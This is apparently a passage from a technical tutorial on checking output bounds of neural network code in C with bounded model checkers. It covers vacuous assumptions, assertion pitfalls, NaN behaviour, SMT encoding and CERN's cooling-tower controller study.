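Together with the box, this condition leaves a triangle that excludes the corner (1, 1), where the output was 5. Where neuron a is zero, the output is x + 4y, which is now at most 4. Elsewhere it is 3x + y, which is at most 3. The bound out ≤ 4 therefore holds on the triangle, although it fails on the square. If the real inputs obey such a condition, leaving it out can produce counterexamples that could never occur. The checker evaluates the condition in `float` arithmetic, so it also admits a few pairs whose exact sum is just above 1 but rounds to 1, such as y = 1 and x = 0.00000003, but these don't affect the result here.

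Assumptions that relate one input to another also let a program compare two runs of a function. To state that a function never decreases, Manino and colleagues create two inputs, require that x2 ≥ x1, evaluate the function on both and compare the results.

### Inputs in steps

A checker has fewer cases to consider if the inputs can take fewer values. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, limit the input values for a cooling-tower controller at CERN. They make each temperature a nondeterministic 16-bit integer, restrict it to a range such as 200 to 250, and divide it by 10, so the network receives 20.0, 20.1 and so on up to 25.0.

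The integer input can take 51 values, while a `float` can take 2,621,441 values between 20 and 25. With three inputs in this range, the integers allow 132,651 combinations and the floats about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An ordinary loop could quickly run a small network on every integer combination, without a checker.

The price is that the proof covers only the steps. Consider a network with one input and three neurons:

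out = 100·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.45) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The network's output is 0 at every multiple of 0.1, apart from rounding, but 5 at x = 0.45. A check in steps of 0.1 would miss the peak between 0.4 and 0.5 and wrongly confirm that the output never exceeds 1.

A limit on the network's slope can extend a check of grid points to the inputs between them. For the running example, the output is 3x + y on one side of the line 2x = 3y and x + 4y on the other. With steps of 0.1, every input has a neighbour on the grid that is at most 0.05 away in x and in y, so the outputs differ by at most 0.05 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.25. Checking 121 pairs would then show that the output never exceeds 5.25 anywhere in the square, again apart from rounding, though this bound is weaker than the true one.

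If the sensor outputs whole tenths of a degree and the deployed code converts them in the same way, the grid contains every input that the network can receive.

In C, the conversion has a trap of its own. Dividing one integer by another drops the remainder, so `235 / 10` is 23, while `235 / 10.0f` is 23.5. With the first form, the 51 temperatures collapse to six, from 20 to 25. For inputs between 0 and 1 it is worse still:

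```c
int i = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
__VERIFIER_assume(i >= 0 && i <= 10);
float x = i / 10;          /* only 0 or 1 */
float x_ok = i / 10.0f;    /* 0, 0.1, ..., 1 */
```

The program compiles and the checker accepts it, but x is 0 for every i below 10. If y has the same mistake, a safe verdict covers only the four corners of the square. Sena and colleagues deliberately use these four inputs in a small illustration where x and y are Booleans. For the running network, the corners are enough to find the maximum because both neurons enter the output with positive weights, which makes the function convex. Negative output weights remove that guarantee, as the three-neuron network shows.

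### When no input is left

If the assumptions contradict each other, for example `x >= 1.0f` and `x <= 0.0f`, the input region H is empty and the checker discards every execution. It then finds no violations, so it reports both out ≤ 5 and out ≤ −1000 as safe. This is logically correct, because any claim about every input in H is true when H is empty. The CProver manual's *Modeling with Assumptions* page leaves it to the user to ensure that some choice of values satisfies the assumptions.

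Assumptions can contradict each other by mistake, as in `x >= 1 && x <= 0`, leaving no valid inputs. Manino and colleagues report that this happened in two files of the first NeuroCodeBench, `lunarlander_26_unsafe.c` and `lunarlander_90_safe.c`, which concern a neural controller for a lunar lander. Constants in their input ranges had lost their exponents. To use invented numbers, a range from 2.1e-3 to 4.5e-3 would become one from 2.1 to 0.0045 if the lower limit lost its `e-3`. The community found the error while preparing the benchmark for SV-COMP 2024, and restoring the exponents fixed it.

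The file names contain the expected verdicts, so the mistake is easier to notice in the file marked unsafe. A correct checker would answer "safe" for that file, and the mismatch with the label gives someone a reason to look. For the file marked safe, a correct checker would give the expected answer without checking any inputs. A user with a new network is also hoping for "safe" and is unlikely to question that answer.

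The usual test is to replace the real assertion with one that is always false:

```c
float out = network(x, y);
assert(0);    /* expect "unsafe" */
```

If any permitted input reaches the false assertion, the checker must report a violation and print that input. If it reports "safe" instead, no execution reaches the assertion, and any earlier proof with the same assumptions was vacuous. The false assertion belongs after the network, in place of the real one, because some workflows add assumptions about the network's intermediate variables, and those can contradict each other too.

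This test passes if even one input satisfies the assumptions, so it does not catch a region that is merely too small. The harness with the integer division would pass it. An assertion such as `assert(!(x > 0.4f && x < 0.6f))` helps by probing points that should be in the region. It should also fail, but with the integer division it would not. CBMC's `--cover` option, for which ManKier lists an `assume` criterion, can produce coverage information about the assumptions, which can help locate the statement that blocks the executions.

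These probes take a few minutes and are worth running, because the only sign of an assumption that is too strong is a quicker proof. An assumption that is too weak is easier to notice, since it usually produces a strange counterexample.

### Who guarantees the range

Even a correctly written input box is an assumption about the data the deployed network will receive, and nothing in the harness shows that those values will lie between 0 and 1. Sena and colleagues scale all input data to this range before training and before use, so they know the range in advance. But if the scale is chosen from past data, a measurement larger than any before it would come out above 1. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues rely on the limited range of water temperatures, which is reasonable, though a broken sensor can report values outside it.

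The best answer is to have the calling code enforce the range:

```c
float guarded_network(float x, float y, int *fault)
{
    *fault = !(x >= 0.0f && x <= 1.0f &&
               y >= 0.0f && y <= 1.0f);
    if (*fault)
        return 0.0f;
    return network(x, y);
}
```

The condition is the same as in the assumptions, so it also rejects NaN and infinity. The program now tests this condition instead of assuming that the environment satisfies it, so the harness can call `guarded_network` with unrestricted inputs and the bound of 5 holds without any assumption. The system still has to respond sensibly when `fault` is 1, for example by switching to a simpler controller.

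Clipping a value to the range instead of rejecting it also works for ordinary numbers. A NaN may still pass through or turn into a harmless-looking number, depending on how the clipping is written, as with the clipped neurons.

If the caller is too large to analyse together with the network, one can verify them separately. The caller's verification asserts the input range just before the call, so the checker has to prove that every call satisfies it, and the network's verification then assumes the same range. Neither joint nor separate verification can detect a sensor stuck at 0.5, because that value is within the range and the output bound holds for it.

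## Stating the bound as an assertion

The harness already creates the inputs, restricts them and calls the network. One more line states the bound and completes the program:

```c
#include <assert.h>
/* network() as above */

int main(void)
{
    float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    float y = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    __VERIFIER_assume(x >= 0.0f && x <= 1.0f);
    __VERIFIER_assume(y >= 0.0f && y <= 1.0f);
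    float out = network(x, y);
    assert(out >= 0.0f && out <= 5.0f);
    return 0;
}
```

A correct checker that finishes in time reports "safe". If the assertion becomes `assert(out <= 4.0f)`, the checker must report "unsafe" with a counterexample such as x = 1 and y = 1, where the output is 5. The solver could also return any other pair from the triangle where x + 4y exceeds 4, which covers an eighth of the square.

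`assert` is a C macro. If a build defines `NDEBUG`, as release builds often do, the preprocessor removes every assertion. A checker that receives the file after that step has no bound to check and reports "safe" for any network.

### Searching for the tightest bound

A checker decides whether a proposed bound holds, but does not compute the network's maximum. Repeated queries can find it. In the running network, a is at most 2 and b at most 5, so the maximum lies somewhere between 0 and 7. Each query tries the middle of the remaining interval. A safe verdict lowers the upper end to the bound just proved. An unsafe verdict raises the lower end to the output of the counterexample, which is higher than the bound that failed. The search might go like this:

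| Bound tried | Verdict | Counterexample | Maximum lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | unsafe | x = 0, y = 1, output 4 | 4 and 7 |
| 5.5 | safe | | 4 and 5.5 |
| 4.75 | unsafe | x = 0.9, y = 1, output 4.9 | 4.9 and 5.5 |
| 5.2 | safe | | 4.9 and 5.2 |
| 5.05 | safe | | 4.9 and 5.05 |

Ten queries are enough to shrink an interval of length 7 to less than 0.01. Halving the number of remaining `float` values each time, instead of the interval's length, finds the exact maximum in at most 31 queries. A good guess can reduce this further. Here `assert(out < 5.0f)` fails at (1, 1) and `assert(out <= 5.0f)` holds, so two queries show that the maximum is exactly 5.

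An inconclusive verdict moves neither end. For many tools, a bound further from the true maximum is easier to check, but this may not hold for software verifiers. Manino and colleagues tested six error limits on each of their polynomial networks, three too low and three high enough, with every limit twice the one before. The limits further from the threshold were not easier for software verifiers, so loosening a bound that timed out may not help.

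Comparing results for different bounds can also reveal errors in the tool. If it reports that an upper bound of 4.5 holds and then finds a real counterexample to 4.75, the first result was wrong, because any output above 4.75 is also above 4.5.

### The competition form

SV-COMP programs state the same thing with a function called `reach_error()`. The property to prove is that no execution starting in `main()` ever calls it. For the running example, the assertion becomes:

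```c
if (!(out >= 0.0f && out <= 5.0f))
    reach_error();
```

The `if` has to test for unacceptable outcomes, so its condition is the negation of the assertion. This negation is easy to get wrong by hand. The condition `out < 0.0f || out > 5.0f` works for ordinary numbers, but with `&&` in place of `||` it is never true, so `reach_error()` is unreachable and every network passes. Many benchmark files avoid the problem with a helper, `__VERIFIER_assert(c)`, which takes the assertion's condition without negation and calls `reach_error()` if it is false.

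The printed harness that Manino and colleagues use to illustrate the format has an error in the other direction. It is meant to check whether a ReLU returns zero for inputs that are not positive, but a semicolon directly follows the `if` condition. The semicolon ends the `if` statement, so the next line calls `reach_error()` in every execution, and the program is unsafe even when the ReLU is correct.

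### When the output is NaN

For ordinary numbers, "out is at most 5" and "out is not greater than 5" mean the same. In C they differ for NaN, because both comparisons are false:

| out | `out <= 5.0f` | `!(out > 5.0f)` |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | true | true |
| 6 | false | false |
| NaN | false | true |

A NaN output therefore violates the first assertion and satisfies the second. Likewise, in the competition form, a NaN output does not trigger `if (out > 5.0f) reach_error();` but does trigger `if (!(out <= 5.0f)) reach_error();`.

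On the square, the running network never produces NaN, so either version works. The two versions give different results for the earlier sum of two neurons clipped at 0 and 6, if the conditionals pass NaN on. With unrestricted inputs, `assert(out <= 12.0f)` fails, but only because `out` can be NaN, while `assert(!(out > 12.0f))` holds. If the output goes to a motor or a valve, the `<=` version is the right one, since NaN is not a speed or a position.

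If the property doesn't cover NaN inputs, the assumption should exclude them. *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, by Manino, Farias and colleagues, does this in a file that checks that tanh never exceeds 1. The file assumes that x is not NaN and asserts `islessequal(y, 1.0f)`, which gives the same result as `y <= 1.0f`.

### Other properties in the same form

A classifier returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score wins. To state that class 0 wins for every permitted input, the harness compares the scores:

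```c
assert(s[0] > s[1] && s[0] > s[2]);
```

With `>=`, the assertion would pass on a tie, even though the deployed code might choose another class. Calling the deployed selection function and asserting that it returns 0 avoids this problem. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum of them all. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, apart from ties that rounding may create, so the assertion can compare the scores before softmax and the checker doesn't need to handle exponentials.

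Some properties concern two runs. To state that the running network's output never falls when x rises, the harness calls the network twice with the same y:

```c
/* x1, x2 and y: nondeterministic, between 0 and 1 */
__VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= x1);
assert(network(x2, y) >= network(x1, y));
```

This assertion holds. The price is that the checker has to analyse two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLUs.

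The corresponding claim for y is true of the formula, where the output rises by at least as much as y does, but false for the code. With x = 1, raising y from 0.00000029 to 0.0000003 lowers the output from about 3.0000005 to 3.0000002, because the program rounds a and b separately before adding them. Manino and colleagues give a similar counterexample for SoftSign, which returns 0.9375 for 15 but 0.93749994 for a number slightly above 15. If drops this small are harmless, the assertion should include a tolerance, for example `>= network(x, y1) - 0.00001f`.

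Monotonicity can also supply output bounds. If the output rises with every input, its lowest and highest values on a box of inputs are at two opposite corners, so running the network at those corners gives both bounds. Manino and colleagues used this for their Hopfield networks, which are recurrent networks that restore a damaged pattern.

An assertion is a claim about all inputs, but an engineer may want to know whether some input exists, for instance one that brings the output between 2 and 2.1. The trick is to assert the opposite:

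```c
assert(!(out >= 2.0f && out <= 2.1f));
```

The checker reports "unsafe" and might print the counterexample x = 0 and y = 0.5, where the output is 2. Here "unsafe" means that some permitted input gives an output in the range, and the counterexample is one such input. "Safe" would mean that no permitted input does.

One group of benchmarks by Manino and colleagues encodes a Boolean formula in a network's weights so that one output can reach 1 while the other is 0 only if the inputs satisfy the formula. The assertion forbids that combination. For one file, with 21 variables and 126 clauses, the expected verdict is "safe" because the formula has no solution. If a formula were satisfiable, a counterexample to the assertion would be a solution.

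Dedicated network verifiers often read properties in a format called VNN-LIB, where `assert` has a different meaning than in C. Fernández Adiego's *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN* gives an example in which six `assert` lines set the input ranges and two more require the first output to be at least as large as each of the others. The tool then searches for an input that satisfies all eight. In a C harness, the first six would be assumptions, and the last two would describe the violation. If the last two were copied unchanged into a C assertion, the checker would try to prove that the first output is always the largest, rather than that it never is.

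### The cooling towers at CERN

The CERN study by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues is the fullest published use of these forms on one controller. The cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator, have three modes. In ventilation mode a fan cools the water, in showering mode the fan is off and natural draught cools it, and in bypass mode the water does not pass through the spray. A model predictive controller can solve an optimisation problem at every time step to choose the mode and fan speed that save the most energy. That takes more computing power and memory than a programmable logic controller (PLC), the usual industrial control computer, can easily provide. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the model predictive controller. They checked a preliminary version with four hidden layers of eight neurons each.

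CERN's tool PLCverif translated the network's PLC code into C and passed it to CBMC. The three input temperatures ranged from 20 to 25, from 23 to 27 and from 8 to 21 degrees, in steps of 0.1 degrees. CBMC unwound the network's loops 9 times, which is one more than the number of layers or the number of neurons in the widest layer, whichever is larger. It unwound the loop for the PLC's repeating cycle twice, because one property compares consecutive cycles.

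The six properties were:

1. Mode reachability: some input leads to each of the three modes.
2. Fan speed reachability: some input leads to each of four speed ranges, from 0–20% up to 80–100%.
3. Fan speed constraint: in ventilation mode, the speed stays between 60% and 100%.
4. Monotonicity: if the mode is ventilation and all temperatures rise, the mode remains ventilation.
5. Softmax overflow: no output of the softmax is negative.
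6. Robustness: a slight change of the inputs does not change the mode.

The researchers also gave the properties to the SMT solver Z3 and, where possible, to nnenum, a dedicated network verifier. For the first two properties, which consist of several queries, the times are given as means with standard deviations.

| Property | Counterexample | nnenum (s) | Z3 (s) | PLCverif with CBMC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
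| Mode reachability | yes | < 1 | 454 ± 88 | 4932 ± 5908 |
| Fan speed reachability | yes | < 1 | 1741 ± 1588 | 6162 ± 5909 |
| Fan speed constraint | yes | not possible | 1049 | 2469 |
| Monotonicity | yes | < 1 | 727 | 144 |
| Softmax overflow | no | not possible | not possible | 11 |
| Robustness | yes | not possible | 2820 | 3517 |

Five of the six properties produced counterexamples, but only those to the fan speed constraint and to monotonicity point to problems in the network. For the two reachability properties, a counterexample is the desired result, and for robustness it shows where the border between two modes lies.

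nnenum was by far the fastest, but it needed the most preparation. The researchers translated the weights by hand, dropped the softmax and split the network in two, because nnenum accepted only one output. Properties that involve both the mode and the fan speed were then out of reach. CBMC could express all six and worked on the code meant for the PLC. Because PLCverif's counterexamples might have been artefacts of the translation, the researchers replayed them on the original code in a PLC simulator.

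The fastest way to check all six properties was to test every combination of inputs. The three ranges allow only 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations, and a Python program tried them all in 288 seconds, while CBMC's queries took more than twelve hours in total. A model checker was therefore unnecessary for this network with these inputs. But steps of a hundredth would raise the number of combinations to about 261 million and the Python program's time to about three days, and further inputs would multiply that time again. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif as far as its speed allows, then a dedicated network verifier, with a simulator to confirm its results.

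The network does not seem to have gone into service. Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023), in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, say it was not yet deployed. A CERN poster describes a different energy-saving controller that has run the towers since 2020. In 2025, Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, still listed the cooling-tower network among CERN's applications but reported no deployment. They also concluded from the literature and their own experience that model checking does not suit deep networks or networks with many inputs, because the state spaces are too large and floating-point computations too demanding. The kind of controller the network was meant to imitate is also rare at CERN. Classical control still dominates CERN's industrial systems, according to Schofield (2025), in *Model Predictive Control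 for Industrial Control Systems at CERN*.

### Wrong specifications

A checker can only prove the property written in the file, which may differ from the one its author intended. In the first version of NeuroCodeBench, `logistic_1_safe.c` and `tanh_1_safe.c` reversed the inequality by calling `isgreaterequal` instead of `islessequal`. The second file therefore asserted that tanh is always at least 1, which is false at x = 0, when it should have asserted that tanh is always at most 1. Like the empty input ranges, this error was discovered before SV-COMP 2024, and Manino and colleagues corrected both files.

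Another file from that version had the right assertion but the wrong expected verdict. The output of its Hopfield network approaches 1 but does not quite reach it for every input, so the expected verdict should have been "unsafe". Chalupa (2023) submitted a correction to the competition's benchmark collection that December.

The assertions that the CERN study prints also contain oddities. PLCverif reads them from special comments in the PLC code, and according to Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022), in *PLCverif*, such a comment gives an expression that should always be true at that point. For the fan speed constraint, the printed expression is, in C notation:

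```c
mode == 0 && (speed > 1 || speed < 0.6)
```

As printed, this assertion describes the violation. It requires the controller to always be in ventilation mode with the fan outside its range. The other five assertions begin with NOT, which seems to be missing here. Without it, any input that leads to another mode would count as a counterexample. CBMC ran the C code in the study's published files, *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023), so that code, rather than the printed listing, determines what it checked. Separately, the researchers replayed one counterexample in the PLC simulator and confirmed that the network breaks the constraint. However, they attribute that counterexample to nnenum, which by their own results could not check this property.

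The monotonicity assertion is harder to interpret. As printed, it requires mode 2 whenever the three temperatures exceed 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1. But ventilation is mode 0 in both the fan speed constraint and Fernández Adiego's slides. The slides also illustrate monotonicity as a comparison of two runs, in which a higher temperature must not lead to a lower fan speed. Fan speeds appear as percentages in one assertion and as fractions in another, although both use the same variable.

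The softmax assertion can miss an overflow. It checks that no output is negative, because the researchers regarded a negative value as a sign of overflow. In standard floating-point arithmetic, an exponential that overflows becomes infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. The comparison `NaN < 0` is false, so the assertion would hold even if the softmax had overflowed. Requiring each output to be at least 0 would catch the NaN.

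Whether anyone notices a wrong assertion depends, as with assumptions, on its direction. The reversed tanh bound demands too much, so the checker returns a counterexample for someone to look at. An assertion that demands too little simply passes. Writing `||` for `&&` in the running example is enough:

```c
assert(out >= 0.0f || out <= 5.0f);
```

Every number is at least 0 or at most 5, so `out >= 0.0f || out <= 5.0f` holds for any network that never returns NaN. One precaution is to tighten each limit until the assertion should fail. The verdict should be "unsafe" for `out <= 4.0f`, and also for `out >= 1.0f`, because the output at (0, 0) is 0. With the faulty `||`, changing 5 to 4 still gives "safe", which exposes the mistake. Checking that the tightened assertions fail also guards against assumptions that no input satisfies and a stray `NDEBUG`.

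This does not help if the author misunderstood the requirement. Fink and colleagues describe how a safety engineer writes a requirement, a control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, and a specialist in formal methods encodes the specification for a tool. The three use different vocabularies, misunderstandings are common, and the process often takes several rounds. Showing the safety engineer a few input-output pairs that satisfy the assertion and a few that violate it can catch a misunderstanding.

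### What an output bound leaves out

An output bound covers only a small part of what people mean by "safe". Fink and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a temperature never exceed 60 °C. A cooling-tower network outputs a fan speed, not a temperature. Even if the speed always stays between 60% and 100%, the water may get too hot, because its temperature also depends on the weather, the heat load and earlier decisions. Proving that the requirement holds takes a model of the plant and an argument that covers many time steps. Fink and colleagues note that one can sometimes reduce such a requirement to a condition on single inputs and outputs, but that feedback, delayed effects and instability can prevent this.

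Some networks may have no useful bound. Nobody can write down a range of pixel values that contains exactly the pictures of pedestrians, and for a program that writes text, a limit on any single number is almost no help in ruling out harm.

Controllers are a better fit because their outputs have physical limits. A fan cannot run at 130% and a valve cannot open past 100%, so a command outside the range is a fault whatever the plant is doing. Engineers usually know these limits before anyone trains a network, so they can write the assertion without first defining good behaviour.

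However, two lines of code can enforce such a limit without a model checker. If the program replaces every output above 5 with 5 and every output below 0 with 0, the bound holds for any network, provided the code also handles NaN. This is easy and sensible for a fixed range, and a proof about the network then shows only that clipping is never needed. Proofs are more useful when the right correction is unclear. When CERN's network selected ventilation with a fan speed below 60%, either the speed or the mode might have been wrong. Clipping the speed to 60% would satisfy the constraint in either case, but if the mode was wrong, the fan would run when it should have been off.

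## How the checker turns the program into a formula and decides it

A bounded model checker translates the harness into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some permitted input breaks the assertion. It removes the loops and gives every assigned value its own name, so that each line of code becomes an equation. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula.

### Unwinding the loops

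The checker can translate the straight-line function `network()` directly. In `network_loop()` it first has to unroll the loops. Bounded model checking calls this unwinding, and the number of copies has a limit, k. With a limit of 2, the outer loop becomes:

```c
int i = 0;
if (i < 2) {
    /* body for neuron a */
    i++;
    if (i < 2) {
        /* body for neuron b */
        i++;
        assert(!(i < 2));    /* unwinding assertion */
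    }
}
```

The last line is an unwinding assertion, which checks that the loop would stop at this point. Here `i` is 2, so the assertion holds and two copies are enough for every input. With a limit of 1, `i` would be 1 and the assertion would fail. This would show only that the limit is too low, not that the network's output can go outside its bound.

Without this check, a safe verdict could be worthless. Suppose the checker cuts the loop off after one pass and assumes, instead of asserting, that the loop has ended. Every execution of this program needs two passes, so the assumption rules out every execution, and the checker would report any bound as safe, just as it would if the input region were empty.

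Bounded model checking is incomplete for programs in general, because a violation may need more than k loop passes. In feedforward network code the number of passes is fixed, so some k is always enough, and the unwinding assertions confirm that the chosen k is large enough.

A user who does not know k can let the checker raise it step by step. In each round of the incremental method that Sena and colleagues used in 2020, the checker first looks for violations, assuming that all loops have ended. This assumption excludes executions whose loops are still running, but any violation found in the others is real. If the checker finds none, it tests whether all loops had ended. If they had, the program is safe. Otherwise, k goes up and the next round starts.

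### One name for each value

In C, the statement `u += W[0][0] * x` changes the value of `u`. Read as an equation, u = u + 2x would be true only for x = 0. The checker therefore renames the variable at every assignment, which gives static single assignment form. For neuron a in the loop version, the result is:

u₁ = 0
u₂ = u₁ + 2x
u₃ = u₂ − 3y
u₄ = u₃ + 0
h₀ = ite(u₄ < 0, 0, u₄)

The term ite(c, p, q), short for "if-then-else", equals p if the condition c is true and q otherwise, like `?:` in C. A ReLU written as `if (u < 0) u = 0;` leads to the same term. After the `if`, the variable holds either its old value or zero, so the checker merges the two branches by introducing a new name for the variable and setting that name equal to ite(u₄ < 0, 0, u₄).

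Since no name ever changes its value, the order of the equations no longer matters.

### The formula

The straight-line version of the running network needs only one name per variable. Joined with the assumptions and the negated assertion, its equations are:

0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ y ≤ 1
∧ ua = 2x − 3y
∧ ub = x + 4y
∧ a = ite(ua < 0, 0, ua)
∧ b = ite(ub < 0, 0, ub)
∧ out = a + b
∧ ¬(0 ≤ out ≤ 5)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first line comes from the assumptions, the next five from the code, and the last from the assertion. The assertion is negated because the solver searches for a violation. Any solution contains a permitted x and y for which the program's output lies outside the bound, so it is a counterexample. If the formula has no solution, the bound holds for every permitted input.

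Solvers call a formula with a solution satisfiable. This is easy to misread, because "satisfiable" here means that the program is unsafe.

With the bound changed to 4, one solution is x = 1, y = 1, ua = −1, ub = 5, a = 0, b = 5 and out = 5. The solution includes every intermediate value, and the checker prints these values as the counterexample's trace.

In SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, the same formula over the real numbers looks like this:

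```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(define-fun ua  () Real (- (* 2.0 x) (* 3.0 y)))
(define-fun ub  () Real (+ x (* 4.0 y)))
(define-fun a   () Real (ite (< ua 0.0) 0.0 ua))
(define-fun b   () Real (ite (< ub 0.0) 0.0 ub))
(define-fun out () Real (+ a b))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x) (<= x 1.0) (<= 0.0 y) (<= y 1.0)))
(assert (not (and (<= 0.0 out) (<= out 5.0))))
(check-sat)
```

A solver such as Z3 should return `unsat`. With 4.0 in place of 5.0, it should return `sat`, and `(get-model)` then prints values that satisfy the formula. As in VNN-LIB, `assert` adds a condition that a solution must meet, so the C assumptions and the negated C assertion both become `assert` lines.

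### Deciding it by hand

The cheapest attempt is interval analysis, which passes ranges through the program in place of numbers. Since x and y lie between 0 and 1, 2x lies between 0 and 2, and 3y between 0 and 3. The remaining ranges follow:

| | lowest | highest |
|---|---|---|
| ua = 2x − 3y | −3 | 2 |
| a | 0 | 2 |
| ub = x + 4y | 0 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 5 |
| out = a + b | 0 | 7 |

Interval analysis proves that the output is never negative, which is half of the assertion. It also proves out ≤ 7, but not the other half, out ≤ 5. The limit of 7 is too high because a reaches 2 only at x = 1 and y = 0, while b reaches 5 only at x = 1 and y = 1. Interval analysis keeps a separate range for each variable, so it doesn't account for both neurons taking the same y as input.

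The table shows that ub is never negative, so the condition ub < 0 is always false and b is x + 4y. Only one ReLU remains in the formula, which is satisfiable exactly when out can exceed 5.

Splitting on the sign of ua gives the two cases of the original proof by hand. Each is now a question about linear inequalities, which a program can settle mechanically:

- If 2x − 3y ≥ 0, then out = (2x − 3y) + (x + 4y) = 3x + y. Multiplying 3y ≤ 2x by 1/3 and x ≤ 1 by 11/3, and adding the results, gives 3x + y ≤ 11/3.
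- If 2x − 3y < 0, then a = 0 and out = x + 4y. Adding x ≤ 1 to four times y ≤ 1 gives x + 4y ≤ 5.

Neither case allows an output above 5, so the formula has no solution and the program is safe, as far as real numbers go.

The first case depends on combining the two neurons' formulas before substituting any ranges. In that case y is at most 2/3, so b is at most 1 + 8/3 = 11/3. Adding the separate maximum of 2 for a would give about 5.67, which is still too high. The combined formula 3x + y is at most 4, even with the plain ranges for x and y.

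One can also split the inputs and leave the ReLUs alone. Three strips of the square are enough for interval analysis to prove the bound:

| y between | a at most | b at most | out at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1/2 and 2/3 | 0.5 | 3.67 | 4.17 |
| 2/3 and 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

This works well for two inputs, but for the 25 pixels of the letter images, halving every range just once would give about 34 million boxes.

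### What the solver does

An SMT solver automates the split on ReLUs. It treats each condition, such as ua < 0, as a Boolean unknown. One part of the solver, a SAT solver, picks truth values for these unknowns, and another part checks whether the resulting linear inequalities have a common solution. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) names the combination of a SAT solver and the simplex method, which handles the inequalities, as a way to decide formulas of linear real arithmetic.

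When the inequalities contradict each other, the solver records the choices that caused the conflict in a lemma. For example, ub < 0 contradicts x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 whatever the sign of ua, so this conflict rules out two of the four combinations. In a network with a hundred ReLUs, a conflict that involves only three of them rules out 2⁹⁷ combinations. With these lemmas, a solver can sometimes finish when checking every path separately would take too long.

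Until now we have treated x and y as real numbers, but the C program computes with 32-bit values and rounds, so a verdict about the program needs a different encoding. The checker can represent each number as a bit-vector, a fixed-length row of bits, and each operation as a circuit. For example, adding two bits p and q and a carry c gives a sum bit that is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and a new carry that is 1 if at least two are. An integer addition chains 32 of these steps. Floating-point addition also has to align the two numbers and round the result, which takes a much larger circuit. The checker can translate everything into a Boolean formula for a SAT solver, or leave part of the translation to an SMT solver that accepts bit-vectors.

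Over the reals, x + 4y ≤ 5 follows from two inequalities in one step, as shown above. After the translation to bits, the solver has to derive the same fact from hundreds or thousands of small Boolean conditions. Much of the engineering in these tools therefore goes into shrinking the formula before it reaches the solver.

### Shrinking the formula

The checker simplifies the formula using rules that never change its meaning. For example, ite(true, p, q) and ite(c, p, p) both become p, and "c and true" becomes c. The checker also computes any expression whose parts are all constants. In the example program, it can replace `W[0][0]` with 2 and drop the zero biases, at least over the reals. Once it knows that ub is never negative, it can replace the second ReLU with ub.

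Simplification also lets the checker stop unwinding loops. After the second pass, `i` is 2, so the checker reduces the condition `i < 2` to false and stops copying the loop body. Without this simplification, it would keep copying up to the limit.

Slicing removes equations that cannot affect the assertion. If the assertion were `a <= 2`, the checker could delete the lines for ub, b and out. It can delete nothing when checking the bound on out, because both neurons feed the output. Slicing typically removes little from networks whose layers are fully connected. For example, if a property compares two of three class scores, slicing removes the third output neuron but none of the hidden layers.

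Rebalancing changes the order of long sums. A loop adds eight products p₀ to p₇ one after another, but the checker can pair them up:

((p₀ + p₁) + (p₂ + p₃)) + ((p₄ + p₅) + (p₆ + p₇))

Both versions have seven additions, but the longest chain of dependent additions falls from seven to three. Reordering the additions is safe in fixed-point arithmetic that wraps around on overflow, because the total is the same in any order, but it is not safe in floating-point arithmetic, where a different order can change the rounding.

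The last technique gives the solver the results of interval analysis. Sena and colleagues ran Frama-C, an open-source analyser for C code, on the network in their 2021 study and added the ranges it found as assumptions on intermediate variables. For the running network, the new lines would be:

```c
float ua = W[0][0] * x + W[0][1] * y + bias[0];
__VERIFIER_assume(ua >= -3.0f && ua <= 2.0f);
float ub = W[1][0] * x + W[1][1] * y + bias[1];
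__VERIFIER_assume(ub >= 0.0f && ub <= 5.0f);
```

If the ranges are correct, these assumptions exclude no execution, because they already follow from the ranges of x and y. They save the solver from deriving them bit by bit. A wrong range could hide a real violation, so a cautious user can first run the checker with each range as an assertion and turn it into an assumption only after the checker has proved it.

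Interval analysis can sometimes prove every assertion. In Sena and colleagues' small example program, the output line computes f = 3x + y directly from Boolean inputs, and the three assertions, a ≤ 2, b ≤ 5 and f ≤ 4, are all removed before the final query. But these bounds are exactly the limits that interval analysis gives for those expressions. If the output line had added a and b instead, its interval limit would have been 7, and the solver would have had to check a bound of 5.

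Intervals also get looser with every layer, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. More precise methods keep some of the relations between variables, using shapes such as polyhedra in place of boxes. They require more computation, and Sena and colleagues left open whether the smaller search would make up for it.

### Which techniques helped in 2021

The same study measured the techniques one at a time. It ran ESBMC 6.6.0 on the iris and letter networks. The iris network has one hidden layer of seven tanh neurons, and the letter network has two, with ten and four sigmoid neurons. Both use lookup tables. The study checked 52 properties, each in 8-, 16- and 32-bit fixed-point arithmetic, for a total of 156 tasks. The machine had 128 GB of memory, and the runs had no time limit.

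| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Expression simplification off | no task finished before memory ran out |
| Constant propagation off | no difference |
| Slicing off | slightly slower, mostly on short runs |
| Incremental solving on | no gain in speed |
| ESBMC's own interval analysis on | almost no effect |
| Frama-C's intervals added | safe tasks up to two orders of magnitude faster, unsafe ones unchanged |

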